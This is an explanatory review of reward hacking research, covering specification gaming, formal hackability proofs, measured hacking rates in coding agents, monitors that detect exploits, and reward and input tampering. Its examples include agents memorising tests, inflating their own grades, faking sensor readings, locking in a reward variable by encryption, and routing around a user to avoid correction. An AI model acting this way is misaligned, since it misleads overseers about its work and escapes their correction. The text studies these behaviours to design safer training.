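In specification gaming, the sensors and the reward program work as built, but the objective rewards the wrong thing, as with the car rewarded only for speed. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a home-cleaning robot that has to minimise visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Its camera would accurately show a room that looks tidy, so protecting the camera from tampering would not stop the robot from hiding things.

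### The boat race

The best-known case is the racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The boat is from CoastRunners, a game OpenAI had included in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect how well the agent raced.

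The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) described the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which gives an agent reward for steps on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value to each position and the agent's reward for each move is the change in value. Under such a scheme, a boat that went in a circle would lose on the way back whatever it had gained on the way out. The targets in CoastRunners give points again each time they reappear, so a boat keeps earning points for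 as long as it circles.

That repair helps only a designer who has noticed the problem. OpenAI also suggested more general remedies. An agent that imitated human players would try to finish the race, since nearly all of them do. A very small amount of human feedback might also have stopped the circling. Training on many similar games might give an agent a "common sense" idea of what a race is for. But OpenAI pointed out that such an agent might also learn that driving off the road does little harm, which is true in many video games but not elsewhere.

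### A compiler that memorised its tests

Developers now rely on automated tests to judge coding agents, which write more code than anyone can review. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification, starter code and visible tests. In one submission, the "compiler" was a 2,900-line hash table, a structure for looking up stored entries. A compiler should translate any valid program, but this one stored the test inputs and passed without translating them.

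The tests covered a limited number of inputs, but they ran exactly as written, so this was gaming, not tampering. Making the test files read-only would not have prevented it. Many measurements of "reward hacking" also include agents that edit the tests or the script that counts the passes.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

In both cases the designer used a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true reward that is easier to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy by its proxy reward could make it worse by its true reward. They write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if the available policies include some π and π′ with

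J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two functions are *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. One function may still rank two policies equally when the other does not.

The answer depends on which policies the agent can choose. Skalse and colleagues use three policies whose true rewards all differ, and a proxy that assigns the lower two the same reward. For example, suppose a designer values winning a boat race at 2, finishing behind the others at 1 and never finishing at 0, but rewards the agent only for winning.

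| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always win | 2 | 1 |
| Always finish behind the others | 1 | 0 |
| Never finish | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble: win a quarter of the time, otherwise never finish | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The proxy is unhackable with only the first three policies, because it ignores one difference in true reward but reverses none. Adding the gamble makes the proxy hackable, because gambling earns more proxy reward than always finishing behind (0.25 against 0) but less true reward (0.5 against 1). An agent could then raise its proxy reward by giving up a reliable finish for an occasional win.

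Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this happens with almost any proxy once the agent can randomise freely. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result:

1. Take two unhackable reward functions, neither of which gives every policy the same total. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Mix these two policies, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
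3. Any other policy π earns the same first reward as the mixture with some λ = α, and the same second reward as the mixture with some λ = β.
4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them does better than π on one reward and worse on the other. The pair would then be hackable, which contradicts step 1.
5. So α equals β for every policy, and both functions rank all policies in the same order.

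In the table, always finishing behind has the same true reward as winning half the time (α = 0.5) and the same proxy reward as never winning (β = 0). The gamble is the mixture halfway between α and β.

A longer proof covers policies that make a new choice in each state. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. Neither case helps a designer much, because a constant proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is presumably about as hard to write as the true reward. The result also holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

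With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist unless the policies' visits to states and actions all lie on a single line, which is a degenerate case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem needs that exception. For example, suppose a household robot decides which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the reward as long as together they matter no more than any one thing it includes.

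Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", because a pair counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy the agent would never find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that the dishwashing reward would undervalue that. A hackable pair does not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition covers tampering as well as gaming, because it compares only the rewards that policies earn, not how they earn them.

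### Does gaming grow with capability?

Early experiments suggested that specification gaming can get worse as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. Five of the nine reward functions produced agents that did poorly on the intended objective, and in four of those cases behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

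In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp waited indefinitely. Designers who tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect this.

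Not every proxy failed this way. In the Atari game, agents that scored by surviving without shooting also earned more true reward as their networks grew, although some exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start.

Later measurements on language models show no simple trend. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked its reward in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. METR may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30 per cent of runs, and on one task it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests o3 may have hacked more often on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and the software around the model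 was different.

These percentages include behaviour other than specification gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that METR's cases include models exploiting visible tests and models exploiting the evaluation infrastructure. It treats the cases as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared models on the same tool-using tasks and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2 per cent, both with no exploits. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 79.5 per cent with an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples, had the highest rate. These results, from models released in 2024 and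 2025, suggest that training may matter more than capability. The exploit count again covers more than specification gaming, because it includes attempts by o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero to change a task's constraints.

SpecBench measures gaming by comparing an agent's results on two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, such as each command in a database. The held-out tests combine these features as a real user would, but add no requirements beyond the specification. A reference program passes both sets. The "reward hacking gap" is the share of visible tests an agent passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes.

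Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and held-out pass rates varied widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points in tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found.

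Part of the disagreement arises because Zhao and colleagues count any failure on the held-out tests towards the gap, whether the agent memorised answers or made an unintentional mistake that appears only when two features interact. Weaker models probably make more of these unintentional mistakes.

The two sets of tasks also differ in how they score the intended solution. On the highway ramp, stopping scores higher than merging, so an agent that gets better at maximising its score will eventually stop. A correct compiler passes every visible test, so it scores as well as a lookup table. A capable agent loses no points by writing the real compiler, while a weaker one may manage only the lookup table. If this explanation is right, greater capability reduces gaming when the intended solution can earn full marks and increases it when a shortcut scores higher.

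*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a loophole in each of 89 coding tasks, so a program can detect whether an agent has used it. This avoids counting honest mistakes as specification gaming. The paper also varies how much the prompt reveals about the loophole and publishes 2,225 records of agents at work. An agent could still exploit a flaw that nobody planted, which this method might not detect.

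### Repairs and second checks

Designers can correct a reward function after they see how agents behave under it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that an agent optimising the repaired reward gets at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. This standard is much weaker than unhackability, but designers can meet it without writing a perfect reward.

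Held-out tests can reveal gaming that visible tests miss, as in SpecBench, but only while the agent's score doesn't depend on them. If developers repeatedly choose whichever version does best on the held-out tests, they become another proxy. Held-out tests also can't reveal an error that both sets of tests share, such as omitting a requirement nobody wrote down.

Adding a different kind of check helps if it does not fail in the same cases as the existing checks. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) studied Terminal-Wrench, a collection of coding-agent runs that includes some exploits the agents' prompts had asked for. Language-model judges reviewed the runs, with the threshold for flagging set so that 5 per cent of honest runs were wrongly flagged. The judges caught 62 per cent of the exploits when they could read the agent's reasoning, with the original request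 removed, and 44 per cent when they could see only its actions.

Belenky and colleagues also trained two small detectors, one that read the agent's reasoning and one that did not. On a sample with 167 exploits, the detector that read the reasoning caught 143. The other caught only 7 that the first missed, and it wrongly flagged 43 honest runs that the first cleared. So two checks that read the same log can be far from independent. A more useful second check would test the finished program on something new.

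### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also keep the flawed reward and limit how far the agent departs from behaviour they already accept. Besides quantilisation, they can use *regularisation*, which reduces the reward by a penalty that grows as the agent moves away from a base policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why this can work. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary conditions. Average speed tracks commuting time fairly well when people drive normally, but human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the usual correlation is weak evidence about that case. The paper calls a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 over the states and actions of the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

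They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the agent has moved from the base policy. It is 1 if the situations the agent gets into are on average twice as common under its policy as under the base policy, and 4 if they are five times as common.

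Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the agent improves its proxy reward by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have decreased.

Chatbot developers commonly use a different penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model on a reward learned from people's judgements, minus a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. For distributions P and Q, the divergence is the sum of P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)) over all outcomes *x*. The penalty depends on how much the two models' actions differ, not on the states those actions lead to. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time was a small change in actions, but it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

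Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength found for each method. Higher numbers are better, which for negative numbers means closer to zero. For the chatbot, they used a larger reward model's score in place of the true reward. Penalties on actions and on visited states are equivalent in that environment.

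| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run |

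Each penalty prevented the worst results, and the χ² penalty did better in all four environments. In the pandemic simulator, though, the agent gained little over the base policy and stayed far below what training on the true reward achieved. Choosing the best penalty strength is also easier when researchers can measure the true reward, as they could in these experiments. A designer who can't has to estimate *r* or rely on the χ² penalty working over a fairly wide range of strengths, as it did here.

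*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies another weakness of the KL penalty. The paper treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL penalty, but no more true reward than the base model.

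Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*² under the base model, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also adds at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If the error were light-tailed, with a chance of *e*⁻ᵗ of exceeding *t*, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the χ² divergence is about 100 for both policies, so a χ² penalty would not shrink in this example.

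Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. Rewards from the two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice. Bounded rewards, such as 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, rule out this kind of runaway error, but they can still be wrong.

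### Errors in automatic verifiers

Much current training of reasoning models and coding agents uses pass-or-fail rewards. A verifier is a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when a fixed verifier accepts some wrong responses. It describes models that were supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples but often listed each example's label instead. The verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels.

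Let *p* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is *p*, while the share of correct responses is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 50 to 60 per cent while *q* rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the average reward rises but the share of correct responses falls from 45 to 42 per cent. Wrong responses can also reinforce themselves, because they contribute more to the next training update as the model produces more of them.

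The training record contains prompts, responses and the verifier's decisions, and it would look the same whether every accepted response was correct or some were not. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this record can tell the two cases apart. They also prove that no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also losing correct ones. Regularisation uses only the policy and the verifier, so it cannot give that guarantee either, but it can still help when its assumptions hold, as in the bound for correlated proxies.

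Extra information about correctness removes the obstacle. In an audit, someone determines whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use a sample of audits to correct each training update, which makes wrong responses less likely and correct ones more likely if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's tendency to reinforce errors. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell until they applied the correction, which reversed the trend.

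Their analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but real tests sometimes do. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports that OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified partly because many of its tasks might reject a correct solution. Training on such tests would penalise an agent for doing what the designers wanted. Audits of accepted responses would not find these errors, so designers would also have to check some of the rejected responses.

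## When does an agent gain by tampering with its own inputs?

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), compared four idealised agents that could falsify their own observations, and found that whether an agent gains by doing so depends on what it tries to maximise. They based all four on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and plans perfectly. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what an agent would do if learning and planning were no obstacle.

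### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the real world, and a *delusion box* between that world and the agent. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a small program to the box. The program turns the true observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The box represents any means an agent might have of controlling its own sensors.

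| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | What it still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum | Everything except the true reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by what it observes, as soon as possible | Yes, to produce observations that satisfy the goal | Only its own fakes |
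| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence | Only its own fakes |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently | The real world |

The agents do not know in advance that the box exists, so using it is a gamble. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent thinks that there is a box with probability *p*, and that it would average a reward of *h* by acting honestly in a world with a box. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If the agent programs the box, it can expect at least *p*. If it acts honestly, it can expect at most *ph* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box would give it a perfect reward. It therefore uses the box at the latest when

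*p* > 1/(2 − *h*).

An agent that averages 0.5 without tampering needs to be about 67 per cent sure, and one that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence, because the value of reaching its goal halves with every step of delay. If faking success takes one step and real success takes eleven, using the box has the higher expected value once *p* exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

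The knowledge-seeking agent has no such incentive. It wrote the box's program, so the output can teach it nothing new about the outside world, and it would lose real information by using the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that only wants to learn would not necessarily do what people need, such as driving a passenger home. Their argument is also informal and covers an agent that already knows its true environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

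"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" also considers an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. Once a reinforcement-learning agent has set its reward to the maximum, it can lose that reward only if the code keeping it there is changed. The paper argues that, under simplified conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

Everitt and colleagues describe a more practical hypothetical version in their study of tampering. A program that administers a computer system finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the value again.

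### Reading a causal influence diagram

Ring and Orseau needed a separate argument for each agent. A *causal influence diagram* allows a more general test. It is a graph, without loops, of an agent's decisions (squares), the events around it (circles) and the rewards it tries to maximise (diamonds). A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

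An agent can gain by influencing an event only if the event lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this for diagrams with a single decision, where that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, and calls the possible gain an *instrumental control incentive*.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on, so there is a path:

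posts → later opinions → clicks

The system might therefore gain by changing the user's opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, and the system would benefit from choosing them, but it can't because no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions.

An event can also fail the test because it has no effect on the agent's payoff, even though the agent's decision affects it. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Every fire he sets there might destroy the car, but he gains nothing from destroying it because the insurance payment doesn't depend on it.

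Everitt and Carey's team define the incentive by asking what would happen if the agent could change its decision's effect on one event while leaving all the decision's other effects alone. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that event if this would change the expected reward under every optimal policy. If the diagram has no path from the decision through the event to the reward, either the decision cannot change the event or the event cannot change the reward. The expected reward then stays the same whatever the probabilities and payoffs are, so the diagram alone rules out a gain.

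When there is a path, the theorem guarantees only that *some* set of probabilities and payoffs fitting the diagram would produce an incentive. The real probabilities and payoffs may not, so a diagram can rule out that an agent gains from an event but can't prove that it does.

A missing path rules out an incentive to tamper only if the diagram is accurate. If the designers overlook a way for the agent to reach its reward program, they will leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude from the theorem that the design is safe from tampering. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. They are still useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them, and *MONA* (2025) applies the path theorem to a current training method.

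### Reward settings within reach

Everitt and Hutter's study (2019, revised 2021) uses these diagrams to model both reward function tampering and input tampering. It illustrates each with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area.

In the 2019 version of the grid for reward function tampering, the observed reward at each step is

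*r* = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The settings start at the values the designer wants, θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1. But each setting is also a tile on the grid, and the agent flips it between +1 and −1 by standing on it. The agent gets the most reward by flipping the rock setting to +1 and then filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds.

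The formal model is an *MDP with a modifiable reward function*. It divides the full state into an ordinary state *s*, which covers the agent and the blocks, and the reward settings θᴿ. An action at step 1 can then affect the reward at step 2 in two ways:

*a*₁ → *s*₂ → *r*₂

*a*₁ → θᴿ₂ → *r*₂

The agent follows the upper path when it pushes a diamond into the goal area, and the lower path when it flips a setting. The agent may gain by tampering with θᴿ because it lies on a path from an action to a reward.

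Whether the agent gains depends on details that the diagram leaves out, such as the length of the episode. The grid has one diamond and three rocks. Suppose all four objects fit in the goal area, and that after delivering the diamond the agent needs until step 40 to flip the rock setting and push in its first rock. In an episode of 30 steps, flipping the setting earns it nothing. In an episode of 100 steps, if all three rocks are in place by step 60, tampering adds at least 3 × 40 = 120 to the observed reward. The path from action to settings to reward is the same in both episodes. Under the original settings, a goal area with one diamond and three rocks earns −2 per step.

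Everitt and colleagues mention another exception, which is that an agent has no reason to change a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward. Their model also assumes that the settings never affect the ordinary state directly. That assumption could fail if other agents can read the settings, because an agent might then change its own reward function to make a promise believable.

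### Diamonds taped to the lens

In the other grid, the reward program stays as the designer wrote it, but the agent can alter the program's inputs. A camera shows only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area.

The agent can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to the camera's view, or another that adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to parts of the lens. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

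The grid contains one real diamond, which the agent can deliver by moving up and then right. That earns a reward of 1 per step. But the agent gets the highest observed reward by visiting the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show diamonds, then going to the goal area. The camera can then show four diamonds there while the real one is still where it started.

This model is a *partially observable MDP with modifiable inputs*. As before, θᴼ stands for the sensor settings. The intended path and the tampering path are:

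*a*₁ → *s*₂ → *o*₂ → *r*₂

*a*₁ → θᴼ₂ → *o*₂ → *r*₂

Both paths reach the reward through the observation, so the reward program receives the same kind of image whether the diamonds are real or fake.

Designers also have fewer ways to remove the incentive for input tampering than for reward function tampering. A reward function is usually a program that the designer can run on any input, including an imagined future, but the relationship between the world and a camera image is much harder to write down or consult.

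### What the designer meant to stay fixed

In both grids, the agent only walks onto tiles, so we can't call some of those steps tampering without knowing what the designer intended.

A plain MDP does not contain that information. It combines the blocks, the agent's position and the reward settings into a single state and assigns that state a reward. If the goal area holds one diamond and three rocks, the reward is −2 when the rock setting is −1 and 4 when it is +1. Stepping on the tile takes the agent from one state to another, just as pushing a block does. The same states, actions and rewards could also describe a game in which players are supposed to pull a lever that makes rocks valuable, so nothing in the MDP distinguishes that game from the tampering example.

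The designer separates the ordinary state from the reward function's parameters, θᴿ, and specifies how θᴿ is allowed to change. Everitt and colleagues count a change as reward function tampering when the agent breaks conditions that the designer meant to hold. It is not tampering if the designer flips the rock setting to correct it, or if a falling rock knocks the switch by accident.

Their definition of input tampering also depends on what the designer intended. The agent tampers when it pushes the relationship between the world and the observation outside its intended range. Some variation is normal, because a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head. Wiping a dirty lens also changes the relationship, but the designer would presumably approve.

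The relationship has to concern the features that matter for the task. A camera with a picture taped over it still accurately shows what is in front of it, but its image no longer depends on whether there are diamonds in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues suggest a loose test, which asks how the observation would change if someone intervened on the feature itself. If someone took the real diamond away, an uncovered camera would show an empty tile, while the covered camera would show the same four diamonds as before.

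*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) defines an action as task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the state of the world. This definition looks more objective, but the modeller still has to decide which facts belong to the task. For example, taping a picture to the lens is task-focused if the modeller counts the picture as part of the state of the world.

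Whether the *agent* meant to tamper is a separate question. Under a test proposed by Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose an agent walks across the rock-setting tile on its way to a diamond. If it would take another route once it knew the setting would flip anyway, it crossed the tile in order to flip the setting. If it would still cross the tile because that is the shortest way, the flip was a side effect. Kumar and colleagues had no principled way to tell these cases apart in REALab. Ward and colleagues' test offers one if researchers can guarantee the flip and see how the agent adapts.

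Ward's team prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward. The same condition applies to instrumental control incentives.

### One camera or two

An agent that covers its lens with fake diamonds may no longer see where it is going. If the agent and the reward program share a camera, falsifying the reward's input also falsifies the information the agent acts on. The diagram includes this cost as a path from an observation through a later action to a later reward:

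*o*₂ → *a*₂ → *r*₃

The agent uses the observation to make its next decision, so it benefits from better information. This gives it a reason to keep the observation accurate, which works against its reason to fake it.

How much this restrains the agent depends on what it still has to do. In the grid, the agent only has to reach the goal area and stay there, so a blocked view hinders it little. The car that fakes its arrival has stopped driving and no longer needs its true location. The restraint would be stronger if the car also lost points for collisions recorded by a bumper sensor it could not falsify, because it would then need to see the road whenever it moved.

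Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face the same trade-off once the environment can alter their code. They have to replace their observations to benefit from the box, so they cannot see threats while they use it. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding or removing threats, before it uses the box. The reinforcement-learning agent avoids this problem because its reward is a separate part of the observation. It can falsify that part and keep an accurate view of everything else.

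Suppose a car steers by camera but earns its reward from a GPS reading. It can falsify the reading to raise its reward without affecting the camera images it needs to steer. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect the net incentive for input tampering to be stronger when the agent and the reward function use different observations.

### When tampering is certain to pay

A diagram cannot establish that an agent gains by tampering, but stronger assumptions can. Africa and Ting consider an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1, and assume that:

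- one manipulating action always gives an expected observed reward of 1;
- no task-focused action gives more than some amount *r*_task, which is below 1;
- the manipulating action is available in every state.

The agent can then get the maximum reward of 1 at every step by always manipulating. If it takes a task-focused action instead, it immediately loses at least 1 − *r*_task. It can't make up the loss later, because it would have received the maximum at every later step anyway. Manipulation is therefore better in every state, however much the agent discounts future rewards.

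These assumptions are hard to meet. The rocks-and-diamonds agents do not meet them because they must spend time walking to the special tiles. In practice, tampering may also fail, or someone may notice and stop it.

A language model that grades its own work meets these conditions if the grade is its reward and its honest grades would average below 1, because it can always give itself full marks. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three setups. In the first, an outside measure set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. When Llama's grades set its reward on a summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy was only about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward and the model did not grade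 itself.

Only some of the generous grading came from the incentive. In summarising, self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Part of that second gap may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with a reference and can give a good summary a low score. The incentive's effect is clearer in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where grades were about 0.20 too high when they set the reward and close to accuracy or below it when they did not. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so tampering did not always replace doing the task.

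Agents may also tamper when they would do better not to. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that could refill their own "satiation" signal, a reward for having their needs met. The researchers capped the total reward from refills, and solving the task was the best policy in every setting they checked. Yet in both tasks, agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, ended their episodes with their needs met and the task unsolved. They did worse with the signal than without it. A modest penalty for each refill was enough to make them do the task again.

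This does not contradict the path theorem, because the signal lay on a path to reward. But both the theorem and Africa and Ting's result concern optimal policies, which training may never find. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report a similar problem in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds. Further reinforcement learning widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, because the model was already competent enough to settle on a high-reward strategy before finding a safer one.

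## Which training methods remove the gain from tampering?

An agent can gain by tampering only if a causal path leads from one of its actions, through its reward process, to the reward it maximises. Designers could try to block that path by isolating or encrypting the reward program, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. They instead propose changing what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by tampering, even though it still can. They describe several such designs for idealised agents, and other researchers have trained real agents on related principles.

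### Judging plans by the current reward function

A standard agent that considers rewriting its reward function scores the resulting future with the new function. If it flips the rock setting on the grid to +1, every rock it then delivers counts as a gain. *Current-reward-function optimisation* removes this benefit. At step 1, the agent scores all future states with the settings it has now:

R(*s*₂; θᴿ₁) + R(*s*₃; θᴿ₁) + …

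The agent's first action comes too late to affect θᴿ₁, so the path *a*₁ → θᴿ₂ → *r*₂ is gone. If the present settings penalise rocks, a goal area full of rocks is a bad result, however much a rewritten program would reward it. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can change any part of their own code.

The agent still follows whatever reward function it has at each moment, so its aims can change from one step to the next. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive an update, and then spend time removing them to make room for diamonds. Whether it resists such an update depends on whether its plans take the change of aims into account.

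The 2021 version of the grid illustrates the difference. Its settings at first wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. A user is standing on the agent's direct route, and when the agent passes the user, the settings are reset to the intended values.

One version of the agent, which Everitt and colleagues call *TI-considering* (TI stands for time inconsistency), predicts that a new reward function will change what it does later. This creates another path:

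*a*₁ → θᴿ₂ → *a*₂ → *s*₃ → R(*s*₃; θᴿ₁)

If the user corrects the settings, the agent will start gathering diamonds, which are worth less than rocks under its current settings. It therefore walks around the user, stays off the tiles that flip the settings, and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering too, so this version replaces one kind of tampering with another.

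The *TI-ignoring* version plans as if it will choose every later action by its present reward function, although it will actually use whichever function it has by then. In its plans, θᴿ₂ has no effect on *a*₂, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a correction. It takes the direct route, passes the user and then gathers diamonds. It also has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user had been waiting in a far corner, it would presumably have kept gathering rocks.

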